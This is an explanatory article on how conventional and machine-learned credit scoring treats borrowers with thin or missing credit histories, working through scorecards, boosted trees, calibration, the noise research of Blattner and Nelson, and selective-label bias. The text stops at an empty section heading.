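# How machine-learned credit scoring can disadvantage small businesses, startups and borrowers with little credit history

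## How do lenders score borrowers, and who has too little history to be scored well?

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fall seriously behind on a debt. A credit score is a number that ranks applicants by that estimate. The method goes back to 1941, when David Durand applied statistics to instalment loans. It spread through American consumer lending in the 1970s and 1980s, as automated systems replaced the judgement of individual loan officers. The most widely used scores in the United States come from the company FICO. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, each is a three-digit number that it calculates from a person's file at Equifax, Experian or TransUnion, the three big credit bureaus.

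For most of that time the formula behind a score was fairly simple. Some lenders, mainly large banks and fintech firms so far, now use machine-learning models, which find complicated patterns in past loans without anyone specifying them in advance. Both methods base their predictions on the applicant's own history and that of earlier borrowers with similar files. People who have never borrowed and newly opened companies have almost no history to use. A lender may turn such an applicant down because they are a bad risk or because it has too little information to judge, and outsiders usually can't tell which from the refusal alone.

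### From application to decision

Suppose a 23-year-old applies for a second credit card. She opened her first fourteen months ago, has never missed a payment on it, and owes 85 percent of its limit.

The lender starts with the borrower's credit bureau record, which lists her accounts with their ages, balances and repayment history, plus any collections, repossessions or bankruptcies. The application form adds details such as her income. If the lender uses a FICO score, that score has five components. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) gives their weights as 35 percent for payment history, 30 percent for amounts owed, 15 percent for length of history, and 10 percent each for new credit and the mix of credit types. Her clean record raises her score, but her nearly full card lowers it. Having only fourteen months of credit history also lowers it, through no fault of hers.

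A lender can also build its own model to estimate a borrower's probability of default, which requires a definition of default. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) counted a default if, in the first twelve months of a new account, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt, repossessed the collateral or began foreclosure. Under that definition, someone who pays 60 days late has not defaulted.

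The lender then sets a cut-off. A cautious lender might decline everyone whose predicted default rate is above 3 percent. When Zhao and Cochran simulated that rule with a conventional model on bureau data, 65 percent of their sample passed. Actual approval rates are lower, since everyone in the sample had already obtained a loan. *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, reports that eight large card issuers approved 41 percent of applications for general-purpose cards in 2024. The rate was 13 percent for applicants with subprime scores (below 620), 31 percent for near-prime applicants (620 to 659), 57 percent for prime applicants (660 to 719) and 84 percent for the top tier.

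Lenders set an interest rate and a credit limit for each applicant they approve. Under risk-based pricing, they charge higher rates to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default. On new general-purpose cards in 2024, the average rate was 30.0 percent for borrowers who scored under 620 and 25.8 percent for those who scored 760 or above. Limits differed far more, at about $2,500 for new near-prime cardholders and $12,000 for those in the top tier. For credit cards, a low score therefore seems to affect borrowers mostly through refusals and small limits, and less through the interest rate, at least among people who got a card.

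### Scorecards and boosted trees

The older kind of model, the scorecard, is usually a logistic regression on a modest number of inputs. The modeller cuts each input into categories and gives each category a value, its "weight of evidence" (WoE). This is the natural logarithm of the share of past defaulters who fall in the category, divided by the share of past repayers who do. Suppose 30 percent of defaulters but only 10 percent of repayers had used more than 80 percent of their credit limits. The weight of evidence for that category is ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. The model multiplies each value by a fitted coefficient and adds up the results to get *z*, the log odds of default:

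*z* = b₀ + b₁·WoE₁ + b₂·WoE₂ + …

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of −2.2 means a 10 percent chance of default. Add 0.81 and the chance is 20 percent.

Anyone can read off a scorecard how much each fact contributed to the score, but it gives each fact the same weight whatever else is in the borrower's file. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85 percent of a credit limit carries the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Lenders can reduce this rigidity by building separate scorecards for a few customer groups, which Zhao and Cochran liken to a model with two layers.

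Gradient-boosted decision trees, for which XGBoost is a common software package, go further. The procedure starts with the same prediction for everybody, say the average default rate of 10 percent. It then computes the error for each past borrower: 0.9 for someone who defaulted, −0.1 for someone who repaid. Next it fits a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no splits, to predict those errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction, computes the new errors and fits another tree, often hundreds of times over. In the notation of Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, the accumulated correction is

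f(x) = ν·h₁(x) + ν·h₂(x) + … + ν·h_M(x)

where x is the applicant's data, each h is one tree and ν, the learning rate, is the fraction.

A tree might split first on whether a borrower uses more than 80 percent of the limit and then, only for those who do, on whether the oldest account is under two years old. Borrowers who land in the same final branch share the same correction. A nearly full card can therefore count for a lot in a young file and for little in an old one, or the reverse. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on simulated bureau data. They built into the data a pattern in which an older file meant more or less risk depending on how much of the limit the borrower used. Ordinary weight of evidence often missed the pattern, but their estimates from boosted trees recovered it. The simulation shows that the method can find such patterns, but not how common they are in real files.

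### Ranking borrowers and getting the rate right

The usual measure of a scoring model is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if a model predicts default risks of 30 and 8 percent for two borrowers who default, and 12, 5 and 2 percent for three who repay, there are six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The model ranks five pairs correctly and gets one wrong (the 8 against the 12), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

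Differences between real models look tiny on this scale. On bureau data, Zhao and Cochran got 0.865 from logistic regression and 0.883 from XGBoost, or about 18 more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand. The gap between the same two methods is 0.004 in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), while Kanziga and colleagues' results on Taiwanese card borrowers imply a gap of about 0.056. How much machine learning adds seems to depend heavily on the data, and probably also on how much care went into the scorecard.

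AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all five numbers in the example would leave it at 0.83, but a lender who set interest rates by the halved numbers would lose money. AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates. If a calibrated model predicts a 5 percent default rate for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 50 of them should default. Modellers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the actual default rate. They can often correct a mismatch by passing the predictions through a fitted curve. Kanziga and colleagues use a logistic curve, a technique known as Platt scaling.

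A model can be well calibrated overall and still wrong about a group. Suppose 50 of those 1,000 borrowers default, as predicted, but 45 of the defaults are among the 800 with long files and only 5 are among the 200 with short files. The short-file borrowers then default at a rate of 2.5 percent, although the model predicted 5 percent. A lender with a 3 percent cut-off would turn all 200 away, even though their actual default rate as a group is below it. Short-file borrowers can also be riskier than predicted while the overall default rate stays at 5 percent, in which case they get credit too cheaply.

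### No record, no score, short record, bad record

People use "credit invisible", "unscorable" and "thin file" loosely, sometimes for the same group. It helps to keep four kinds of applicant apart.

Someone who is credit invisible has no record at a national bureau at all. The lender's query comes back empty.

Someone with an unscored record has a credit file, but it holds too little information or nothing recent. To produce a score, FICO requires at least one account that is at least six months old, and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. FICO defends the rule as the minimum for a reliable score that reflects a person's current finances. Other companies' models may produce a score for some of these files, so whether a person is unscored depends partly on which score the lender buys.

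A thin but scored file meets that requirement only narrowly. FICO (2026) defines thin as fewer than three accounts, and "new to credit" as less than 36 months of reported history. The 23-year-old meets both definitions. Such people can have decent scores, but rarely excellent ones. They make up about 22 percent of borrowers scoring between 620 and 679, 25 percent of those between 680 and 739, and 5 percent of those at 800 or above.

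Lenders have much more evidence about borrowers with a long record of missed payments than about those with little credit history, so the low scores of borrowers who missed payments may be quite accurate. But a score of 640 can come from fourteen uneventful months with one card or from ten years of borrowing with a default in the middle, and a lender can't tell which from the score alone.

### How many people have too little history

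For a decade, the standard estimate of "credit invisibles" in the United States, meaning adults with no credit record, was 26 million, from a 2015 CFPB report. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cut the figure for December 2010 nearly in half, from 25.9 million adults (11.0 percent) to 13.5 million (5.8 percent).

The mistake arose because the CFPB can't directly count "invisible" people, those without credit records. It instead subtracts the number of credit records, estimated from a sample, from the number of adults in the census, so records missing from the sample inflate the invisible count. The sample behind the 2015 report lacked files that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The CFPB also counted files that contained only lenders' inquiries as credit records. Correcting that smaller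 error alone would have raised the invisible share from 11 to 12 percent, but the missing files had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

Most of the people removed from the invisible group were reclassified as unscored. The corrected unscored share for 2010 is 12.7 percent (29.7 million), compared with 8.3 percent in the original report. The total share of adults without a score barely changed, from about 19 percent to about 18. But a lender looking up the reclassified people would find a credit file. Most of these files held only collections or closed accounts, and some of that information was negative.

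By December 2020 the number of credit invisibles had fallen to 7.0 million, or 2.7 percent of adults. Another 9.8 percent, about 25 million people, had unscored records. Files with no recent activity accounted for 5.9 of those 9.8 percentage points, and files with too little information accounted for the other 3.9. So the typical person with an unscored record is someone whose borrowing has lapsed rather than a young first-time borrower. These numbers are six years old, but the Federal Reserve was still using them in October 2025, when it confusingly labeled the 25 million "thin file".

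The correction led to a small disagreement about priorities. In American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association suggests that credit invisibility is rare enough that it may need only case-by-case treatment. Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network replies, in effect, that attention should shift to people with a file and no score. Chen's point is reasonable for the 7 million credit-invisible people, but it doesn't extend to those with a file and no score, a group more than three times as large.

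Much larger estimates also circulate, mostly from the credit bureaus, and they use wider definitions. The Equifax estimates cited by Zhao and Cochran include everyone with two or fewer accounts, whether or not they have a score. Goldman (2025), writing for Equifax in *Alternative Data*, sets the limit at four accounts. Wright, writing as an Experian executive in *Helping Lenders Say “Yes” to More Potential Borrowers*, counts everyone who cannot borrow at mainstream rates, including people with long, bad credit records.

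| Group | US consumers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No bureau record (December 2020) | 7.0 million | Kambara and Luce |
| Record but no score (December 2020) | about 25 million | Kambara and Luce |
| Two or fewer accounts (2022) | 62 million | Equifax, in Zhao and Cochran |
| Four or fewer accounts | 61 million | Goldman |
| No access to mainstream rates | 106 million | Wright |

The two Equifax figures are inconsistent. A limit of four accounts should include more people than a limit of two, yet the count is a million lower. Goldman also counts 16 million people with no file, more than double the CFPB's number. It seems safest to use the CFPB's figures for people without a score, and to treat "about 60 million" as a rough estimate of how many have only a few accounts.

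Outside the United States the counts are rougher still. Singhal and ElShazly (2026) write in *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, that 3 billion people worldwide lack an adequate credit history and 1.3 billion have no bank account. The 3 billion is an order of magnitude at best, because "adequate" could mean many things. For East Africa, Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2021 World Bank survey in which fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda had an account at a financial institution, and fewer than two-thirds in Kenya. Mobile money fills much of the gap. In such places a missing or thin credit file is normal, and a lender using an American-style score would have little data to put into it.

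Lenders usually judge a small firm partly on its owner's personal credit file. According to FinRegLab, many rely heavily on the owner's personal credit score when they assess smaller loans. If the 23-year-old starts a company next year, her record with her one credit card will be part of its first loan application.

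## Why does a short credit history make a score less reliable?

Suppose a 23-year-old with one credit card has made every payment for fourteen months. Most people who will repay their next loan could show a lender the same record, but so could many who won't, because their financial problems often take longer to appear. A lender could tell the two groups apart much more easily with ten years of payments on eight accounts. With only fourteen months, the lender's best estimate gives some weight to her record and otherwise relies on whether similar applicants repaid.

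### Leaning on the group average

Statisticians write that guess as

prediction = group average + k × (signal − group average)

The "signal" is the applicant's risk as her own record would suggest it, taken at face value. The "group" is everyone the lender can't otherwise tell apart from her, for instance all applicants with one account under two years old. The weight k lies between 0 and 1:

k = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

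Noise here means the gap between the risk a borrower's record suggests and their true risk, caused by luck or missing information. Without noise, k is 1 and the lender can rely on the record alone. As noise grows, k falls towards 0 and the prediction moves towards the group average.

Suppose risk is measured in score points, and a group has an average of 660 and a standard deviation in true risk of 60. If an applicant's record indicates 740 and the noise has a standard deviation of 30, k is 0.8 and the best prediction is 724. If the noise has a standard deviation of 90, k is about 0.31 and the prediction is 685. For an applicant whose record indicates 580, the same increase in noise raises the prediction from 596 to 635. The added noise lowers the first applicant's prediction by about as many points as it raises the second's, and the group's average prediction stays at 660.

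A longer history reduces noise because the accidents in it average out. Suppose each account gives an independent measure of the borrower's risk, with a noise variance four times the variance of true risk. Then k is 0.2 with one account, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with sixteen. Real accounts aren't independent, since one lost job can cause missed payments on all of them in the same month, so k probably rises more slowly.

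The formula has long been used in the theory of statistical discrimination, which explains how people without prejudice can still treat individuals differently because of group averages. Edmund Phelps set it out in 1972 for employers who judge job applicants by test results. In 1977 Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain examined tests that are less reliable for one group than for another. An employer who pays each worker her predicted output will underpay strong candidates from the group with less reliable results and overpay weak ones. A lender with a cut-off either approves or rejects each applicant, so it matters a great deal whether the group average is above or below the cut-off.

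### Two kinds of borrower and one cut-off

In a hypothetical pool of applicants, half are good borrowers, who default 2 percent of the time, and half are bad borrowers, who default 20 percent of the time. The lender can see only whether an applicant's record is clean or blemished. The record matches the borrower's type 95 percent of the time in thick files and 65 percent of the time in thin files.

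Among 1,000 thin-file applicants, 500 have clean records, of whom 325 are good borrowers and 175 are bad. Good borrowers default 2 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, so the expected default rate for thin-file applicants with clean records is 8.3 percent. Among 1,000 thick-file applicants, 500 also have clean records, but 475 of them are good borrowers and only 25 are bad, so their expected default rate is 2.9 percent. A lender with a 6 percent cut-off approves the thick-file applicants with clean records and refuses every thin-file applicant. It therefore refuses all 500 good borrowers with thin files, but only 25 of the 500 with thick files.

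The lender's 8.3 percent risk estimate is perfectly calibrated for thin-file applicants with clean records, and an interest rate based on it would cover the losses. Yet no applicant in the group has an 8.3 percent risk. Nearly two-thirds have a 2 percent risk and no way to show it. A clean record would have to match the borrower's type about 78 percent of the time to get anyone in this pool under the cut-off.

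Now change only the pool, so that 90 percent of applicants are good borrowers.

| Pool and file | Predicted default, clean record | Predicted default, blemished record |
|---|---|---|
| Half good, thick file | 2.9% | 19.1% |
| Half good, thin file | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| 90% good, thick file | 2.1% | 14.2% |
| 90% good, thin file | 3.0% | 5.1% |

A thin-file applicant with a blemished record now has a predicted default rate of 5.1 percent, and the lender approves her. It approves everyone with a thin file, including all the bad borrowers. With thick files, it would have rejected 95 of every 100 bad borrowers and 5 of every 100 good ones.

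The two pools have average default rates of 11 percent and 3.8 percent, on either side of the 6 percent cut-off. Noise pulls each borrower's prediction towards the average for their pool. It therefore hurts good borrowers in the riskier pool and can help bad borrowers in the safer one. Whether fourteen clean months are enough for the 23-year-old depends partly on how people with similar files have behaved.

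### Noisier scores among mortgage applicants

This noise is hard to measure in real scores because lenders never see how the people they refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson (2021) addressed this in *How Costly is Noise?* by looking at those people's other debts.

The researchers used TransUnion credit records for about 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds, mortgage lenders and a marketing database with socio-economic details. They treated a mortgage lender's request for someone's file as an application, and treated the application as refused if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. The refusals therefore include people who changed their minds. They then checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the 24 months after applying. They could do this for most refused applicants because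 about nine in ten had some other credit product.

Falling behind on another debt is a rough stand-in for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42 percent of those who fell behind on another debt also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4 percent of everyone else. But roughly two-thirds of the people who had trouble with their mortgage had not fallen behind on another debt. The measure is better suited to judging the credit score itself, because score developers usually aim to predict serious delinquency in general.

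The score was VantageScore 3.0, from a joint venture of the three big bureaus. Its AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants (the bottom quarter by estimated income) and 0.868 for everyone else. Both gaps are more than three times the improvement that Zhao and Cochran got from boosted trees, although they used different data.

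There are two reasons to be careful with these gaps. First, Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses and used a bureau's estimate of income, rather than observing race or income directly. Second, AUC falls when the members of a group are similar in risk, even if the score measures each member's risk well. This second problem is one reason to look at the more elaborate model later in the paper, which estimates noise and true risk separately.

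### Is the file or the formula at fault?

A score could work badly for a group because the modellers fitted it mostly to other people, or because the group's files contain less useful information. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson trained three models of their own on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants. One was a logistic regression with 35 inputs, and the other two were machine-learning models, a random forest and XGBoost, with 219 inputs.

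Training a separate model for each group, or giving both groups equal weight in training, barely changed the AUC gap between minority and non-minority applicants, which suggests that poor model fit is not the problem. The gap was 0.047 with a single XGBoost model, 0.048 with separate models and 0.046 with equal weights. The AUC gap between income groups also barely changed.

XGBoost did rank applicants in both groups better than VantageScore. In this smaller sample, it raised the AUC for minority applicants from 0.774 to 0.840, above the 0.829 that VantageScore achieved for non-minority applicants. Some of that improvement may be because they trained the model on this same population. Their claim that better prediction technology can't fix the problem applies to the gap between groups, so a better model could still help minority applicants.

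The contents of the files mattered more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. It was also lower for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for people with none (0.82). Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by the thickness of the file, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. Differences in how the groups were spread across these categories accounted for 46 percent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 percent of the gap for low-income applicants.

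Accuracy seems to be worst for very short files and for files that are both short and contain a serious default. An eight-year file with no default is a much smaller problem, though it still counted as thin in this study, which used the label for anyone with fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history. Thin files without any default were about equally common among minority applicants (14 percent) and non-minority applicants (15 percent), but thin files with a serious default were much more common among minority applicants (24 percent against 11). For non-minority applicants who had never defaulted, VantageScore did about as well on thin files (0.827) as on thick files with a mortgage (0.820). For minority applicants who had never defaulted, it did worse on thin files (0.752 against 0.792).

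The half of the accuracy gap that these categories don't explain is mostly among people with no past default, for whom a model must predict a first default. Payday loans that weren't reported to the main bureaus don't seem to explain it, since adding payday-loan records to the models didn't shrink the gap. In a June 2021 revision, Blattner and Nelson attribute this half to inherent differences in how predictable default is. Someone whose income swings with the economy may default because of a shock that no past record could have revealed. If they are right, fuller credit files would address perhaps half of the accuracy gap, and the rest would need changes outside the credit reporting system, such as steadier incomes.

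### What equal precision would change

To work out what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson modelled a mortgage lender who has two signals about each applicant. One is the credit score. The other bundles everything else, such as income, home equity and what a loan officer learned in conversation. The lender combines them with the formula from earlier, extended to a second signal:

prediction = (h₀·μ + h₁·s₁ + h₂·s₂) ÷ (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)

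Here μ is the group average, and s₁ and s₂ are the signals. Each h is a precision, which is one divided by a variance. For h₀ that is the variance of true risk in the group, and for h₁ and h₂ it is the variance of the noise in s₁ and s₂ respectively. With only one signal, h₁ ÷ (h₀ + h₁) equals the earlier k.

To estimate their model, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often people who barely qualify for a loan default. If lenders had no useful information, these marginal borrowers would default exactly as often as the average borrower, and the better the information, the larger the difference. Blattner and Nelson found marginal borrowers through the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law under which regulators examine whether banks lend in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas shortly before an exam, and the extra loans show how marginal borrowers perform. Their default rates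 were 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for non-minority borrowers. These rates are close, so they are not evidence that lenders were holding minority applicants to a different standard.

The estimated noise in the credit score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants. For low-income applicants, the ratio was only about 1.2. Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which scores were as precise for each disadvantaged group as for its comparison group, while true default risk stayed the same. In the table, a decision is "mistaken" if a lender who knew the applicant's true risk would have decided differently.

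| Outcome | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual precision | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Approval gap to comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Mistaken refusals | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistaken approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

In their abstract, Blattner and Nelson write that equal precision could cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half. For approvals, this holds only for minority applicants. The approval gap for low-income applicants barely changes, and mistaken refusals in that group rise slightly while mistaken approvals fall. This fits the two-type example, in which noise gets some risky borrowers approved. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the exams shifted lending to that group less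 clearly, as Blattner and Nelson acknowledge.

The simulation uses estimates only from refinancing loans in areas where the Community Reinvestment Act applies. It also assumes that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are, and it leaves out interest rates. The figure of one half is therefore rough, but it suggests that noise is a large part of the problem for minority applicants.

In another of their simulations, lenders saw only the credit score. Mistaken refusals then rose from 9.7 to 14.0 percent for minority applicants and from 6.2 to 12.6 percent for low-income applicants. Lenders who also use other information already make up for some of the noise in the score.

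Blattner and Nelson also point out that the problem can perpetuate itself, because people who can't get credit don't build the records that would make their later scores more precise.

### The same score, different delinquency rates

A larger and better-linked dataset complicates the impression that scores shortchange disadvantaged borrowers. For *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) combined credit bureau records with census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They had self-reported race and tax records, so they didn't need to guess race or income. They used the newer VantageScore 4.0.

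One study tracked people born between 1978 and 1985 who had a credit score of 650 in 2016. Over the next four years, 61 percent of Black borrowers, 52 percent of Hispanic borrowers, 47 percent of White borrowers and 39 percent of Asian borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a payment. The share was 54 percent for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income and 43 percent for those whose parents were in the top fifth. Borrowers from disadvantaged groups were therefore riskier than others with the same score, which means the score gaps between groups were smaller than the later differences in delinquency would justify.

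These percentages are far higher than any lender's losses, partly because they include unpaid phone and utility bills that ended up with debt collectors. A lender deciding on a car loan cares about a narrower outcome. The racial differences appeared even among people with no late payments on their 2016 report, and were larger in that group in percentage terms.

VantageScore's developers had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, using ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and showed that it was mainly due to the proxy. Their own prediction model also produced broadly similar patterns, which suggests that the cause is the information in credit files rather than one company's formula. They agree with Blattner and Nelson on this point.

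The mismatch was worst for people in their early to mid 20s, whose credit files are short. Black 25-year-olds were on average 23 percent more likely to become delinquent than White 25-year-olds with the same score. The mismatch had narrowed by age 30, as missed payments appeared in the files, but it never disappeared.

In this data, early delinquency accounted for 65 percent of the gap in scores between young Black and White adults, while the age and type of a person's first account accounted for about 1 percent. The groups had a similar number of accounts on file by age 30, an average of 10 for Black Americans and 11 for White Americans. Blattner and Nelson found that minority applicants more often have only one or two accounts, but their finding concerns people who applied for a mortgage, and an average can hide a difference among people with the fewest accounts. Bakker and colleagues estimate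 that income and wealth together explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the group differences in repayment. They attribute more than half of the differences between hometowns to where people grew up.

Credit scores put reliable Black and Hispanic borrowers at a disadvantage. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a comparison from an earlier version of the research. Among people with spotless repayment records both before and after they were scored, Black 25-year-olds scored more than 30 points below White 25-year-olds, and Hispanic 25-year-olds scored 13 points below. The Black–White gap shrank by more than half by middle age. When the comparison included everyone who avoided a 90-day delinquency over the next four years, the gap was 75 points. Many people in that larger group had missed payments before they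 were scored, which accounts for some of the 75 points.

### How both can be true

*Credit Access in the United States* reports, in the abstract of an earlier version, that its tests for bias "yield results in opposite directions". One test, calibration, checks whether people with equal scores go on to default equally often. The other, which Horwich calls balance, checks whether people who repay equally well have equal scores.

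A score can fail both tests at once in the two-type example. In the earlier pool, half the borrowers are good, and thick and thin files are equally common. Suppose the lender ignores file thickness and gives everyone with a clean record the same score. That score corresponds to a 5.6 percent default rate, the average of 2.9 percent for thick files and 8.3 percent for thin ones. Thin-file borrowers with clean records therefore default more often than their score implies. But 95 percent of good borrowers with thick files get the higher score, compared with only 65 percent of those with thin files.

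Bakker and colleagues found higher delinquency among Black borrowers than among White borrowers at every score, which noise alone can't produce. With noise alone, a disadvantaged group would default more often than other borrowers at high scores and less often at low ones. In the example, thin-file borrowers with blemished records default less often than thick-file borrowers with similar records (13.7 percent against 19.1). Higher delinquency at every score also requires a difference in the groups' average delinquency. Blattner and Nelson simulate noisy scores together with different underlying default rates, and reproduce the uneven default rates in their own data without any slant in the score itself. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of that paper as finding no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, but the 2021 version reports some.

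In the example, the lender could repair the calibration by predicting 8.3 percent for thin files with clean records and 2.9 percent for thick files with clean records. The predictions would be more accurate, since each would match the actual default rate. But the 325 good borrowers with thin files and clean records, whom the lender had approved at 5.6 percent, would now be above the 6 percent cut-off. Across all good borrowers, the average predicted default rate would rise from 9.4 to 10.2 percent for those with thin files and fall from 6.1 to 3.7 percent for those with thick files, roughly doubling the gap between equally good borrowers.

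Bakker and colleagues made a similar calculation for race. If scores used the predictive information in race, which US law forbids, the average gap between Black and White borrowers would grow from about 100 points to about 130. Horwich also mentions a theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that no risk score can satisfy both the calibration and balance tests if the groups have different underlying delinquency rates, unless the score predicts perfectly. Choosing a test therefore partly means choosing whom to protect. Calibration matters most to a lender who has to cover losses and to borrowers who might otherwise get loans they can't repay, while balance matters most to reliable borrowers with a poor record or hardly any record.

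Both studies compare default rates at a given score across race and income groups, not across thick and thin files, so applying their results to thin files requires some inference. Bakker and colleagues' results suggest that people with short files aren't necessarily safer than their scores indicate, and that young adults from disadvantaged backgrounds are more likely to be riskier. They conclude that changing the scoring system would do little to close the gaps between groups. Blattner and Nelson's results concern individuals within a group. Many applicants with very short files are good borrowers whom the lender can't identify, and applying a different formula to the same few facts has limited benefit. More facts about each applicant would raise the scores of some thin-file borrowers and lower the scores of others, including some who now get credit only because the lender knows so little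 about them.

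## Why do models trained on past loans learn least about unfamiliar borrowers?

Even if the 23-year-old's short record describes her accurately, the lender's prediction can be wrong, because it also depends on whether earlier borrowers with similar records repaid. The lender may have lent to few people like her, and may have approved those few for unusual reasons.

### Fifty loans and five thousand

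Suppose a lender has made 5,000 loans, 50 of them to people with thin files, and 4 of those 50 borrowers defaulted. The estimated default rate for thin files is 8 percent. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the default rate and n is the number of loans. For 50 loans this comes to 3.8 percentage points. For 5,000 loans with the same default rate it would be 0.4 points. Four defaults in 50 loans wouldn't be very surprising if the true rate were 4 percent, or if it were 15.

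The way lenders fit models adds to the problem. They choose the version with the smallest average error over all past loans. If the measure is squared error, being 4 points wrong about the 50 thin-file borrowers raises that average as much as being 0.4 points wrong about all 5,000, because 1 percent of 4² equals 0.4². Lenders can therefore end up choosing a version that makes slightly better predictions for everyone else but much worse ones for the 50.

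Scorecards and machine-learning models tend to go wrong in different ways with so few loans. Scorecard builders usually merge rare categories into larger ones, so the prediction for the 50 borrowers is based mostly on other people. A boosted tree can put the 50 in a branch of their own, where its prediction may depend too heavily on four defaults. Modellers guard against this by setting a minimum number of loans per branch or by shrinking extreme predictions, which again moves the prediction for the 50 towards that for everyone else. Flexible models are more likely to give a few defaults too much weight, but both kinds of model are limited by how little information 50 loans contain.

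### Approved borrowers with thin files are unusual

A lender sees whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail, where courts can see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if judges release them.

Suppose 1,000 people with thin credit files applied for loans last year, and the lender approved only the 100 who had a guarantor or paid a large deposit. Three of those 100 defaulted. If a new model trained on these loans has no input for guarantors or deposits, it will link thin files with a 3 percent default rate. If thin-file applicants with neither would default 10 percent of the time, the model will underestimate their risk. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites a more general result by Rambachan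 and Roth: if past decisions were biased against a group, a model trained on approved applicants can, under certain conditions, favour that group.

The model can also overestimate risk. Suppose the lender approved all 1,000 but quoted them a high interest rate, and the 400 safest found cheaper loans elsewhere. If those 400 would have defaulted 4 percent of the time and the other 600 default 14 percent of the time, the model learns 14 percent for a group whose true average is 10. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses real data from Australia's Commonwealth Bank, where an application led to a loan only if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made 21.7 percent of the applications but received 19.7 percent of the loans. This small gap doesn't show whether the people who dropped out were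 safer or riskier than those who stayed.

Selection doesn't always distort a model. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, set out when it does. Training on approved borrowers is safe if

P(default | x, approved) = P(default | x)

where x stands for the facts in the new model. In words, approved and refused applicants with the same facts must be equally likely to default. This holds if the lender decided purely on facts that the new model also contains. It can fail if staff overruled the score for reasons they didn't record, or if the old rule used something predictive that the new model lacks, such as a court judgment for debt. The guarantor in the example is another such fact.

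A lender can't easily check this condition, because it involves the outcomes of people it refused. One statistical remedy needs a fact that predicts default but didn't affect approval once the applicant's risk and other known facts are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two credit-scoring applications and found nothing usable in either. He argues that this is to be expected, since a lender trying to predict default will already have used any such fact.

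### Applicants with no counterpart among past loans

Even if the condition holds, some kinds of applicant may be missing from the past loans altogether. Banasik and Crook give the example of a lender that refuses every unemployed applicant. A model trained on its loans can't use unemployment as an input, because no borrower in the data was unemployed.

The gap can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lending platform that then required a FICO score of at least 660. About 181,000 applicants scored below that, and another 23,097 had no score in the data. Neither group received a single loan. All 53,367 loans went to the remaining 48 percent of applicants, so for more than half of the people who applied, the platform's own loans held no directly comparable case. (A missing score in this dataset may sometimes be a recording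 problem and not a thin file.)

A model will still produce a score for such applicants. Suppose every past borrower had at least 24 months of credit history, and those with longer histories defaulted less often. A logistic regression on the number of months would extend that trend to an applicant with six months and predict a higher risk than for any past borrower. That prediction could be about right or badly off. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a tree can't extend a trend in this way. It puts the six-month applicant in the same branch as people with 24 months and, other things being equal, gives them the same prediction. Many older scorecards do the same because they group credit history into categories.

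### What happened when lenders approved people they would normally refuse

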